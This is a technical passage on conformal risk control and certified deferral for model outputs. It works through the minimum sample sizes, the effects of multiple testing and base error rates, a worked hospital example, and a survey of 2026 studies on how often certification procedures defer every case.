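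The betting bound can come arbitrarily close to the exact floor. The largest possible stake is just under 1/(1 − α), and at that stake each correct answer multiplies the wealth by almost 1/(1 − α). The wealth therefore passes 1/δ after about as many correct answers as the exact bound needs, but a single error reduces it to nearly zero. Practical versions limit the stakes, which raises the floor. Bates and colleagues cap the stake at 1, so at α = δ = 10% their version needs 25 correct answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) caps it at 0.5 and places no bet on the first case, which raises the minimum to 49.

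A tighter bound can't lower the exact floor. Suppose a method certifies a threshold whenever the model gets all k accepted cases right. If the true error is just above α, the method certifies an unsafe threshold with probability almost (1 − α)ᵏ. To keep that probability within δ for every possible model, k must be at least the floor. Using fewer cases would require other data or an assumption about the model.

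CRC's floor is lower because its guarantee holds only on average. After nine cases without an error, the exact 90% upper limit on the error is still 22.6%. The original CRC algorithm from Angelopoulos and colleagues defers every case when the number of labels is below CRC's floor. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, also by Angelopoulos and colleagues, instead assumes that n is greater than 1/α − 1, so its theorem doesn't cover that situation.

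### Accepted cases, not labels

For selective error, k counts only the cases the model accepts, because deferred cases carry no information about errors among accepted ones. The hospital therefore has to label many more cases than k. If a threshold accepts 20% of cases, 110 labels yield 22 accepted cases on average, and almost half of all calibration sets of that size will contain fewer than 22 accepted cases. At a 1% target and a 30% acceptance rate, getting the minimum of 230 accepted cases takes about 770 labels.

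Joint error is measured over every labelled case, which is why RCPS could certify a 20% target from the 20 invented cases and LTT could not.

A more accurate model needs more accepted cases, because a target is useful only if it is below the model's base error rate. A model with a 20% base error rate can use a 10% target, which requires at least 22 accepted cases. A model with a 5% base error rate needs a target below 5%, which requires at least 45.

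### What each error costs

The floor of 22 accepted cases is enough only if the model gets all of them right, and even a good model often makes a mistake. The chance of 22 correct answers in a row is 64% if the true selective error is 2%, and 32% if it is 5%, half the target. The table shows how many accepted cases each bound needs at α = δ = 10% when the model makes errors.

| Errors among accepted cases | Exact | Hoeffding–Bentkus | Simple Hoeffding |
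|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 22 | 116 |
| 1 | 38 | 47 | 135 |
| 2 | 52 | 65 | 153 |

With the exact bound, the first error raises the number of cases required by 16, and the second raises it by another 14. Three errors require 65 cases and four require 78. Four errors in 78 cases is an error rate of 5.1%, so with that many cases the model's observed error rate has to be about half the target.

The requirement grows much faster as the error approaches the target. For large samples, a normal approximation to the exact bound with δ = 10% gives

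k ≈ 1.64 · α(1 − α) / (α − r)²

Halving the gap between the error and the target therefore quadruples the number of cases needed. With a 10% target, the formula gives about 370 accepted cases for an error of 8% and about 1,480 for an error of 9%. The formula's result is too low when there are only a few errors. For an error of 5%, it gives about 60 cases, but the exact bound requires nearly 80. If the true error is 9%, even 1,480 accepted cases may not be enough, because the observed error will be above 9% in about half of calibration sets of that size.

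Bates and colleagues give a rule of thumb that requires more cases than the certification floor. They consider a calibration set large enough when the upper limit is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations this took about 1,000 cases at a risk of 10%, a few thousand at 1% and about 10,000 at 0.1%. With sets of these sizes, the method leaves little of its error allowance unused, whereas below the certification floor it defers every case.

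### The cost of testing many thresholds

The floors so far apply to a single threshold. If the hospital tests G thresholds with the Bonferroni correction, each p-value must be at most δ/G, and the exact floor becomes

k ≥ ln(G/δ) / (−ln(1 − α))

With 20 thresholds and α = δ = 10%, the floor rises from 22 to 51 cases. The same correction raises it from 45 to 104 at a 5% target, and from 230 to 528 at a 1% target. The floor grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so the first few thresholds cause most of the increase. Going from 20 thresholds to 200 adds only 22 cases at the 10% target.

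Each error also adds more to the number of accepted cases needed when more thresholds are tested. With a single threshold, the hospital needs 38 accepted cases if there is one error and 52 if there are two. With 20 thresholds, it needs 72 and 90. Balaji calculates that about 195 accepted cases are needed if the observed error rate is half of a 10% target. No calibration set in that study had more than 158 cases in total.

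One of Balaji's models had a base error rate of 8.9% and got about seven of the 74 calibration problems wrong. With 20 thresholds and the target set at the base error rate, the floor was 58 cases. To get a certificate, the score had to rank 58 correct solutions, 78% of the set, above every error, but it ranked solutions only slightly better than chance.

Some methods treat every calibration case as a possible threshold, so G grows with the size of the set. Zhou and Wang did this with 200 cases and δ = 10%, which requires a p-value of 0.0005. At a 10% target, the exact bound then needs 73 accepted cases without an error, and simple Hoeffding needs about 380. With only 200 cases to accept, even a perfect model would fail with simple Hoeffding. At a 5% target, the two bounds need 149 and about 1,520 cases.

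The same calculation applies to systems that choose among other kinds of rules. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) built PriceCheck to decide which of a language model's answers to serve, using checks that take little compute, such as solving the problem again. It tests 23 fixed combinations of checks, with δ = 5% and a main target error rate of 1.5%. A single combination would need 199 served answers without an error to pass, and correcting for testing 23 combinations raises this to 406.

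### Starting at the strictest threshold

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni correction, but a sequence that starts at the strictest threshold stops at once. If only the top case qualifies and the model gets it right, the p-value at a 10% target is 0.90, so the procedure never tests the remaining thresholds, however strong the evidence for them is.

A first test with k accepted cases always fails if k is below the single-threshold floor. Balaji considers a sequence whose first test covers nine cases. With δ = 10%, that sequence can never certify a target below 23%. The hospital can avoid this by planning to start at a less strict threshold.

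This may explain why Angelopoulos and colleagues used a 25-image cutoff in the ImageNet experiment "to avoid degeneracy". With their target of 15% and δ of 10%, the test needs at least 15 accepted images to pass. If the sequence started with 15 to 24, a single error would stop it at the first test. With 25, the test still passes with one error (the p-value is 0.093). The LTT paper doesn't say whether this is why they chose 25.

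The cutoff doesn't carry over to stricter targets. At a 10% target, a first test with 25 accepted cases fails if there is a single error. At a 5% target, it fails even with no errors, because passing requires at least 45 accepted cases.

Kotte uses a similar rule, with a minimum of 20 accepted cases, and also works down from the strictest threshold that meets it. At a 10% target, that minimum is below the floor for every bound in the study. Kotte's Hoeffding bound is slightly more conservative than the one above and has a floor of 150. If the first threshold tested accepts fewer than 150 cases, the method with this bound defers every case, even if later thresholds accept thousands.

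### Deferrals that more labels cannot prevent

A larger calibration set can overcome all of the problems so far. It can't help with a model that is wrong too often. Let μ be the base error rate, and suppose it is above the target α. Then any rule that keeps the selective error within α must defer at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. To prove this, let a be the acceptance rate and split the model's errors into those on accepted cases and those it would have made on deferred cases:

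μ = P(accepted and wrong) + P(deferred and wrong)

μ ≤ αa + (1 − a)

1 − a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

The second line holds because at most a fraction α of the accepted cases are wrong, and the deferred errors can't outnumber the deferred cases. The third line rearranges the second.

In the 20-case example, 30% of patients were seriously ill. With a 10% target, the hospital would have to defer at least 0.20/0.90, or 22%, of patients even if it knew the true error at every threshold. Kotte derives this minimum for any loss between 0 and 1 and calculates it for several language tasks at a 10% target. For finding names in news text, the largest model had an average loss of 24% and the smallest 42%, so the minimum deferral rates were 15.6% and 35.6%. For one set of open-ended questions, the average error of five models was 80%, so the minimum was 78%.

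Lee and colleagues state the same result as a ceiling on the acceptance rate, equal to the share of correct answers divided by 1 − α, and credit it to Chow's 1970 paper. For PriceCheck's answers, with a base error of 4.3% and a target of 1.5%, the ceiling is 97%, so it barely limits the acceptance rate.

A rule can reach this minimum only if the model would have been wrong on every case the rule defers. Real scores rank cases less well, so the hospital must defer a larger share. If the score is unrelated to whether the model is right, the selective error is μ at every threshold, and the only safe rule is to defer every case, however many labels the hospital collects. Otherwise, the base error limit explains why a model must defer some cases but not why it defers all of them. If the score can single out a group with an error below α, the hospital can usually certify that group with a large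 enough calibration set.

### A worked example with 120 cases

Suppose the hospital has 120 labelled cases and wants an error of at most 10%, with δ = 10%. It sorts the cases by score. The model is wrong on 24 of them, a base error of 20%. The first 12 errors are at positions 17, 50, 63, 69, 74, 78, 81, 85, 88, 91, 94 and 97, and the other 12 are further down. The hospital fixed 20 thresholds in advance using training data, and on this calibration set they happen to accept the top 6 cases, the top 12, the top 18 and so on up to all 120.

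| Accepted | Errors | Observed selective error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 0.531 |
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 0.282 |
| 18 | 1 | 5.6% | 0.450 |
| 24 | 1 | 4.2% | 0.292 |
| 30 | 1 | 3.3% | 0.184 |
| 36 | 1 | 2.8% | 0.113 |
| 42 | 1 | 2.4% | 0.068 |
| 48 | 1 | 2.1% | 0.040 |
| 54 | 2 | 3.7% | 0.083 |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 0.053 |
| 66 | 3 | 4.5% | 0.093 |
| 72 | 4 | 5.6% | 0.142 |
| 84 | 7 | 8.3% | 0.389 |
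| 90 | 9 | 10.0% | 0.588 |
| 96 | 11 | 11.5% | 0.750 |
| 120 | 24 | 20.0% | > 0.99 |

LTT with the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to accept a threshold. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.040, so LTT defers every case. Fixed-sequence testing that starts at the strictest threshold also defers every case, because it stops at its first test, where six correct answers give a p-value of 0.531.

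Suppose the hospital had instead planned to start at the first threshold that accepts at least 38 cases, the fewest with which the exact test can pass with one error. That threshold accepts 42. The tests at 42, 48, 54, 60 and 66 all pass, and the one at 72 fails, so the hospital gets a certificate for accepting 66 cases. With the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, the same plan requires at least 47 cases, so testing starts at 48. The test at 48 passes and the one at 54 fails, so the certificate covers accepting 48 cases. With simple Hoeffding, a test with one error needs at least 135 cases to pass, more than the hospital has.

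The betting bound can give either result at the threshold of 42, depending on where the one error falls after shuffling. With the stakes that Bates and colleagues use, the wealth passes 10 after 25 correct answers, so an error in position 26 or later doesn't change the result. An error in positions 4 to 25 removes 90% of the wealth, and too few cases remain to recover it.

RCPS and CRC limit the joint error, so they can use all 120 cases at every threshold. RCPS with the exact bound allows seven errors and accepts 84 cases. With the simple Hoeffding bound, it allows no errors and accepts only 12 cases, because the margin takes up 9.8 of the 10 percentage points. CRC allows 11 errors, since (11 + 1)/(120 + 1) is 9.9%, and accepts 96 cases.

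| Method | Error it limits | Accepted out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| CRC | Joint, on average | 96 |
| RCPS, exact bound | Joint | 84 |
| RCPS, simple Hoeffding | Joint | 12 |
| LTT, exact bound, planned start | Selective | 66 |
| LTT, Hoeffding–Bentkus, planned start | Selective | 48 |
| LTT, exact bound, strictest threshold first | Selective | 0 |
| LTT, exact bound, Bonferroni | Selective | 0 |
| LTT, simple Hoeffding | Selective | 0 |

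The methods at the top of the table accept more cases partly because they give cleared patients a weaker guarantee. Among the 96 cases that CRC accepts, the observed selective error is 11.5%, above 10%.

If the observed rates are accurate, the 54 deferrals under the best selective rule have three causes. The base error rate accounts for 14, since even a perfect ranking could accept only 106 cases with an error rate of 10% or less. Imperfect ranking accounts for another 16, because the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of 10% or less accepts only 90 cases. The remaining 24 are the extra deferrals that the guarantee requires with this many labels.

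That certificate also depends on the position of a single error. If the second error had been at position 40 instead of 50, the first test would have had two errors among 42 cases and a p-value of 0.195. The sequence would have stopped there, and the hospital would have accepted no cases instead of 66.

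## How often the methods defer everything in experiments

Five studies from 2026 show how often these methods defer every case. In all the results below, the calibration and test cases come from the same population, so the assumptions behind the guarantees hold. Most of the classifiers are small language models answering questions that a computer can grade, so the researchers can repeat the calibration many times, which a hospital could not practically do.

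### Half of the cases or none

Balaji tested seven models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems per model, about as many as an expert could grade by hand. Three scores, which Balaji calls signals, predicted whether a solution was correct:

- Confidence uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words it wrote.
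- J-lens decodes the model's internal states into words and tracks how these change from one reasoning step to the next.
- The probe is a linear classifier trained directly on the internal states.

This gives 21 pairs of model and signal. For each pair, Balaji randomly split the data 1,000 times and ran LTT with the exact bound, a Bonferroni correction for up to 20 thresholds, and δ = 10%.

The main targets were fractions of each model's base error rate, and these base rates ranged from 9% to 64%. With the target at three quarters of the base error rate, the procedure issued a certificate in 10% of draws on average across the 21 pairs, and in at most 10% of draws for 15 of them. With the target at half the base error rate, the average fell to 1%. Even when the target equalled the base error rate, so that accepting every case would have met it, the procedure issued a certificate in only a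 third of draws on average.

A fixed target is closer to what a hospital would use. Five of the seven models had base error rates above 10%. At a 10% target, the probe on one of these five, Qwen3.5-4B, obtained a certificate in 28% of draws. No other signal on the five models obtained one in more than about 3% of draws.

When the procedure issues a certificate, it usually accepts a large share of the cases, as the table shows for five pairs at three quarters of the base error rate. The floor is the smallest share of the calibration set that can certify the target with 20 thresholds. The last column is the average acceptance rate divided by the firing probability.

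| Model and signal | Target | Floor | Firing probability | Average acceptance rate | Acceptance rate when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 12% | 27% | 62% | 39% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 12% | 27% | 22% | 11% | 51% |
| OLMo-3-7B, confidence | 26% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 8% | 44% | 11% | 8% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, probe | 48% | 6% | 38% | 6% | 17% |

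The average acceptance rate in the second row is 11%, but almost no individual draw has a rate near that. The model handles no cases alone in 78% of the draws and about half the cases in the other 22%. A hospital that planned its staffing around an 11% reduction in reviews would usually get no reduction.

The certification floor explains much of this pattern. Qwen3.5-4B had 154 calibration problems. At a target of 12%, the procedure needs 41 accepted problems if none is an error, 58 if there is one error and 73 if there are two. It therefore can't certify a group of fewer than 41 problems, even if every answer is correct. The same explanation fits Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose target was so loose that nine correct answers were enough, and whose certificates covered far fewer cases.

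Weak scores make the outcome more extreme. The error rate is similar at every threshold if the score barely separates right from wrong answers. If the calibration set happens to contain few errors, the p-values are then smallest at the lowest thresholds, where the most cases count as evidence. Balaji found that methods using weak signals obtained certificates at the base error rate by accepting almost everything. Certificates that depend on a lucky calibration set are less trustworthy, as the next section explains.

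Balaji found a similar pattern with conformal selection, a method that compares the scores of new cases with those of the wrong answers in the calibration set. It keeps the average share of errors among the cases accepted from a batch at or below a target α. If the calibration set contains n₀ wrong answers, the method must accept either nothing or at least 1/(α(n₀ + 1)) of the batch. With 25 wrong answers and a 10% target, that minimum is 38.5%. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers and needs a stricter target, both of which raise the minimum. For Qwen3-8B, which tied with Qwen3-4B as the most accurate model after rounding, the minimum was larger than the whole test set. Across all pairs, conformal selection accepted nothing in 74% of draws, even with the target set at the base error rate.

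### The quality of the score

The AUC is a common measure of how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Balaji's simulations separate the effect of the AUC from the effect of the labels. With 154 calibration cases, a base error rate of 16% and a 12% target, the firing probability was 56% at an AUC of 0.82 and 11% at an AUC of 0.71. With an 8% target, the probabilities fell to 9% and 0.5%. A hospital with a mediocre score and an 8% target could therefore label 154 cases and almost certainly still have to defer every case.

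The real models show the same tendency. With the target at the base error rate, each model's average acceptance rate had a rank correlation of 0.79 with its AUC across the seven models, for both the probe and the confidence signal. The correlation with model accuracy was weaker and negative, at about −0.4, although seven models are too few for a firm conclusion. Qwen3-8B solved 91% of the problems but had a firing probability of at most 0.5% when the target was three quarters of its base error rate. That target was about 7%, so the floor was about 72 error-free problems out of the 74 in its calibration set.

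### Few labels, weak scores and bad models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested a simpler score on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and stated its confidence as a whole number, normally up to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which is designed around common misconceptions. Each of the 22 model-task pairs had 200 calibration questions. The procedure used the exact bound with δ = 5% and a Bonferroni correction for the number of distinct confidence values, which averaged about 20.

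Three of the 22 pairs received a certificate at a 20% target, and none did at 10%. The test error rates and AUCs help explain why. The table shows the three certified pairs and four of the others.

| Model and task | Test error | AUC | Acceptance rate at a 20% target | Acceptance rate at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 8.2% | 0.66 | 99.8% | 0 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 10.8% | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
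| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 12.1% | 0.58 | 93.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 0.63 | 43.6% | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC | 24.2% | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 32.9% | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma3-1B, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-14B on ARC is the clearest case of too few labels. Its error rate was 8.2%, so it could have answered every question and met the 10% target. But with 20 thresholds and 200 labeled questions, the exact bound certifies answering every question only if the model makes at most eight errors, and at this error rate it makes about 16. Certifying the target from an observed error rate of 8.2% would take roughly 2,200 questions, or about 750 with a single threshold chosen in advance.

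On ARC, Gemma3-12B had no threshold certified at the 20% error target, although its test error was only 10.8%. Qwen2.5-7B had a higher error rate but did get a certified threshold. Chance is a likely explanation. With 20 thresholds to test, answering all 200 calibration questions can be certified only if the model makes 24 or fewer errors, and a model with a true error rate of 10.8% makes more than 24 in about a quarter of calibration sets. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because Gemma's stated confidence was almost useless for ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct.

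The other 18 pairs without a certificate at 20% all had test error rates above the target, but that alone doesn't force full deferral. Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA also had an error rate above 20%, but its confidence was informative enough for it to answer 44% of the questions. Llama3.1-8B on ARC had an error rate of 24.2%, so in principle it needed to defer only about 5% of questions. However, its confidence had an AUC of 0.54, which gave little indication of which questions to defer.

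For the smallest models, both the answers and the scores were poor. Gemma3-1B was wrong on 76% of the TruthfulQA questions, so the method would have had to defer 70% of them even with a perfect score. Its actual score ranked answers no better than chance. More labels would not change the result for a model like this. Gemma3-12B on TruthfulQA is harder to classify. Its AUC was slightly higher than the certified Qwen model's, but its error rate was 33%. With a larger calibration set, the method might have found a safe group.

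The scores were weak partly because the models reported high confidence in nearly every answer. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every pair, even where accuracy was near chance.

### How much 200 labels leave unused

In a simulation, the true error at every threshold is known, so what a method certifies can be compared with what it could have accepted with unlimited labels. Zhou and Wang simulated scores for correct and wrong answers from two normal distributions 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. They drew 100 calibration sets of 200 cases for each of nine combinations of base error rate and target, with δ = 10%, and treated every calibration score as a possible threshold.

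Seven of the nine combinations have a target below the base error rate. The third column of the table below gives the highest acceptance rate that meets the target, calculated from the two normal distributions. The "uncertified" threshold is the most permissive one whose observed error stays within the target.

| Base error rate | Target | Highest possible acceptance rate | Simple Hoeffding | Exact bound | Trials in which the uncertified threshold exceeds the target |
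|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 86% | 0 | 1% | 49% |
| 30% | 5% | 35% | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| 30% | 10% | 57% | 0 | 0 | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 83% | 0 | 48% | 59% |
| 50% | 5% | 12% | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 0 | 0 | 58% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 0 | 4% | 54% |

Simple Hoeffding certified no threshold in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the base error rate was 10% and the target was 20%, so the model already met the target without deferring any cases.

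Zhou and Wang report that the exact bound recovered much of this loss. In one of their two examples, the average acceptance rate rose from zero to 48%, as the table shows. In the other, it rose from zero to 55%, but the target equalled the base error rate of 10%, so accepting everything would also have met it. The exact bound gave a substantial acceptance rate for only one of the seven useful targets. The betting bound did slightly worse on that target, at 44%.

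Most of these refusals come from a shortage of labels. With a base error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, the score is good enough that a hospital that knew the true error rates could accept 57% of its cases. After correction for 200 possible thresholds, the exact bound needs at least 73 accepted cases without an error, but the 73 highest-ranked cases contain about four errors on average, so 200 labels are too few to prove that the score can meet the target.

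### How often uncertified thresholds fail

In these simulations, with a 30% base error rate and a 10% target, the uncertified threshold accepted 59% of cases on average, close to the 57% achievable at that target. But its error rate exceeded the target in 63% of trials, because the search tends to pick thresholds whose error on the calibration set is low by chance.

Zhou and Wang found similar failure rates on real scores. They used recordings of factory machines, where the task was to detect faults, and a mix of real and AI-generated images. They randomly split the data 50 times, using half for calibration and half for testing. Across the targets they tried, uncertified thresholds exceeded the limit in 20–68% of splits for the machine sounds and in 34–52% for the images. The certified methods exceeded it in at most 2%.

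The certified methods achieved part of this record by accepting nothing. Half of the sound recordings were faulty, and the scores had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.65. At targets of 20% or below, every certified method deferred almost every recording. The image score had a much higher AUC of 0.835, and the exact bound accepted 10% of images at a 20% target and 72% at a 40% target. Nearly half of the images were AI-generated, so even the 40% target was below the base error rate.

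Kotte measured a much lower failure rate for uncertified thresholds than Zhou and Wang did. Kotte tuned thresholds on three different scores for a 10% target, and the error exceeded that target in 7.5–12.5% of settings. Kotte also counted failures differently, across models and datasets, whereas Zhou and Wang repeated the calibration for each setting. Kotte's thresholds were also far more cautious, deferring 85–87% of cases on average, with an average error of about 2%. An uncertified rule can therefore fail rarely if it leaves a wide margin, but the user has no guarantee that the margin is wide enough.

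### When the base error rate is the main obstacle

Kotte's study had more calibration data than the others, between 240 and about 2,170 cases per dataset, but most of its results were still refusals. It combined six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets, up to six scores and four targets from 5% to 20%. Of the 716 configurations, the simple Hoeffding bound certified 51 (7%). A Bernstein bound, which uses a smaller margin when the observed losses vary little, certified 72 (10%), and a betting bound certified 80 (11%). Kotte also checked the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which certified 94 (13%).

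These percentages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The table shows how many configurations the betting bound certified at each target.

| Task | Average loss, by dataset | Configurations per target | 5% target | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 36–54% | 81 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Answering open questions | 44–80% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33–52% | 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
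| Extracting data fields | 3% | 22 | 12 | 19 | 20 | 21 |

Data extraction accounted for 72 of the 80 certificates but only an eighth of the configurations. On the other three tasks, the models' base error rates were above every target. Those tasks made up 624 (94%) of the 665 configurations that simple Hoeffding did not certify.

Kotte says the low certification rates are expected given these high base error rates, but the minimum deferral formula only partly supports that explanation. Under the formula, meeting a 10% target requires deferring on average at least 36% of multiple-choice questions, 40% of cases in the name-finding task and 58% of open questions. These rates are all below 100%, and the betting bound certified eight configurations on these tasks.

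Weak scores probably account for much of the remaining gap. The best general score was self-consistency, which generates ten more answers and counts how many match the original. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across datasets. Three of the other scores had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.62, so the procedure had little chance of using them to find a group with few errors.

The testing order may also have caused some refusals, because Kotte's sequences could start below the certification floor. The counts of certified configurations don't distinguish these refusals from those due to weak scores.

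Data extraction is a clearer example of too few labels. At a 5% target, Kotte's version of the Hoeffding bound needs at least 600 accepted cases, but the calibration set had only 360. The bound therefore certified none of the 22 configurations, and would have certified none even if the model had made no mistakes. The betting bound needs 95 cases without an error, and it certified 12 of the configurations.

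Kotte also varied the size of the calibration set. With 10% of each dataset, or 40 to 361 cases, the betting bound certified 4.2% of configurations. With 40% of the data it certified 10.5%, and with 70% it certified 11.9%. Extra labels helped a lot at first, but had little effect once most of the data extraction configurations had passed. Relaxing the target error rate to 40% helped more on the difficult tasks. The best bound then certified 28% of configurations for finding names, 13% for open questions and 19% for multiple-choice questions, although an error rate that high would be acceptable in few high-stakes uses.

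### When the model accepts too few cases to test

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that accepts an answer to a maths problem only if it finds a formal proof. One language model writes 32 solutions. Another translates the most common answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and a program then searches for a proof. The system accepts a proved answer if three measures meet their cutoffs: how many of the solutions the translation covers, how many the proofs cover, and how far the proved answer leads its unproved rivals.

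Bourigault and colleagues randomly divided 378 problems 20 times, each time into 76 for development, 151 for calibration and 151 for testing. They set a target of 15% with δ = 5% and used the exact bound with a Bonferroni correction for 125 combinations of cutoffs. None of the 20 partitions produced a certificate.

If the system had accepted every proved answer, about 12% would have been wrong on average, which is within the target. But it found proofs for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151 in a calibration set. With 125 combinations, certifying the target requires at least 49 accepted problems without an error, so a typical calibration set had too few proved answers even if all of them had been right.

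In the main partition, the combination that came closest to passing accepted 35 problems and made one error. With the correction, the upper limit on its error rate was 25.7%. If it had been the only combination tested, its p-value would have been 0.024, low enough to pass. Choosing one combination on the 76 development problems and testing only that one on the calibration set produced a certificate in 12 of the 20 partitions.

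Bourigault and colleagues got an even larger improvement by replacing the translator, a general coding model, with a model of similar size trained to write formal proofs. The share of problems with a proof rose from 28% to 79%, and the full search over 125 combinations then produced a certificate in 17 of 20 partitions. The system accepted about 48% of test problems, and 98% of those answers were correct. There were still 151 labelled problems, but far more of them counted as evidence. With a larger version of the same translator, only 64% of problems had a proof, and the search produced certificates in 13 partitions.

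### The results side by side

The shares in this table have different denominators. The certification counts for Balaji and for Bourigault and colleagues are across repeated calibrations on different splits of the data, while the others are across models, tasks or scores. For Zhou and Wang, the table includes only the seven simulated settings in which the target is below the base error rate.

| Study | Calibration labels | Target | Bound | Share certified | Likely cause of refusals |
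|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji | 67–158 | Three quarters of the base error rate | Exact, up to 20 thresholds | 10% of draws on average | Few labels and weak scores |
| *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* | 200 | 20% | Exact, about 20 thresholds | 3 of 22 pairs | Mostly high error rates combined with weak scores |
| Same study | 200 | 10% | Exact, about 20 thresholds | 0 of 22 pairs | As above, but few labels for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC |
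| Zhou and Wang, simulations | 200 | 5–20% | Simple Hoeffding, 200 thresholds | Average acceptance rate of zero in all 7 settings | Few labels and a loose bound |
| Same simulations | 200 | 5–20% | Exact, 200 thresholds | Average acceptance rate above 5% in 1 of 7 settings | Few labels for so many thresholds |
| Kotte | 240 to about 2,170 | 5–20% | Simple Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting | 7%, 10% and 11% of 716 configurations | Mostly high base error rates combined with weak scores |
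| Bourigault and colleagues, general translator | 151 | 15% | Exact, 125 combinations | 0 of 20 partitions | Too few proved answers for so many combinations |
| Same study, specialised translator | 151 | 15% | Exact, 125 combinations | 17 of 20 partitions | Errors among the accepted answers in some calibration sets |

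## What an issued certificate does and does not promise

In most of these experiments the procedure deferred every case, and its guarantee held each time. Deferring every case never counts as an error, so a procedure can be valid even if it never clears a patient.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* calls refusal to return a threshold "an informative output, not a failure mode". The paper argues that a procedure that always returns one may deploy a model that shouldn't act alone, whereas a refusal gives the decision back to a human.

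This is a good reason not to use an uncertified model, but a refusal gives the hospital little information about what is wrong. At a 10% target, the procedure returned the same refusal for Qwen2.5-14B on school science questions, where it only needed more labels, and for Gemma3-1B on TruthfulQA, where the model needed replacing.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, takes the opposing view that an error limit means little without a minimum acceptance rate. This view grew out of an experiment in which a classifier met its error target by handling no security alerts at all. Li retrained the classifier with 20 random seeds, could not reproduce the result, and withdrew the claim that the classifier was incapable of the task. The argument for a minimum acceptance rate still holds, because the error limit alone would have allowed the classifier to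 handle no alerts.

### Adding a minimum acceptance rate

Li's system sorts alerts from network intrusion detectors. A language model assigns each alert to an attack technique, and conformal prediction turns the model's probabilities into a set of possible techniques. If the set contains exactly one technique, the system acts on it. Otherwise an analyst looks at the alert.

Li requires a joint error of at most α and an acceptance rate of at least ρ. Since the joint error is the selective error times the acceptance rate, two more limits follow:

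selective error ≤ α/ρ

share of all cases accepted and answered correctly ≥ ρ − α

With α = 5% and ρ = 80%, at most 6.25% of the accepted alerts are wrong, and the system handles at least 75% of all alerts correctly. With ρ = 50%, the limit on selective error rises to 10%.

Certification takes two steps. Li first sets the threshold with 200 labelled alerts, using a conformal method that keeps the joint error within α on average over calibration sets. Li then fixes the threshold, runs the system on m other alerts and records the share it accepts, Â. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true acceptance rate is at least

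Â − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

with probability 1 − δ or more. This step needs no labels, because it only counts how many alerts the system accepts. With δ = 10%, the margin is 3 percentage points for 1,288 alerts and 21 points for 26 alerts.

Li tested six language models on three datasets. With α = 5% and ρ = 50%, 16 of the 18 combinations passed. The lower limits on the acceptance rate for the other two were 35% and 8%. More labels would not have helped those two, because no single threshold could have accepted half of the test alerts while keeping the joint error within 5%. Twelve of the 16 passes were easy to achieve, because the model's base error rate was already at or below 5% and it could have met the error target by accepting everything. Both failures were among the six combinations with a higher base error rate.

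The two limits in Li's certificate also have different guarantees. The acceptance limit holds with 90% confidence for the threshold in use, while the error limit holds only on average over calibration sets. Li therefore gives no single confidence level for both limits together.

Tan defines a stronger guarantee for safety-critical engineering, in which both limits hold together:

P(selective error ≤ α and acceptance rate ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

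Under this definition, accepting nothing counts as a failure. Tan doesn't prescribe a procedure, and no procedure could satisfy the definition for every model, because some models' error is too high at every threshold.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing the procedure to return "infeasible". For each candidate setting, the procedure calculates an upper bound on the selective error, a lower bound on the acceptance rate, and a bound on utility, which is the value of accepted answers minus the penalty for deferrals. With probability at least 1 − δ, any setting it returns meets both the error limit and the minimum acceptance rate. The method could certify acceptance rates 22 percentage points higher than a Hoeffding-based method could on the image-segmentation dataset COCO, but it had no advantage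 on ADE20K, another image-segmentation dataset.

A minimum acceptance rate rules out certificates that cover only a handful of patients. The procedure can still return "infeasible" almost every time, and the certificates it does issue are then less trustworthy than δ suggests.

### How likely an issued certificate is to be wrong

Call a certificate wrong if the true error at its threshold is above α. Full deferral counts as zero error, so a procedure can exceed α only when it issues a certificate. Therefore

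P(wrong | issued) = P(wrong) / P(issued) ≤ δ / P(issued)

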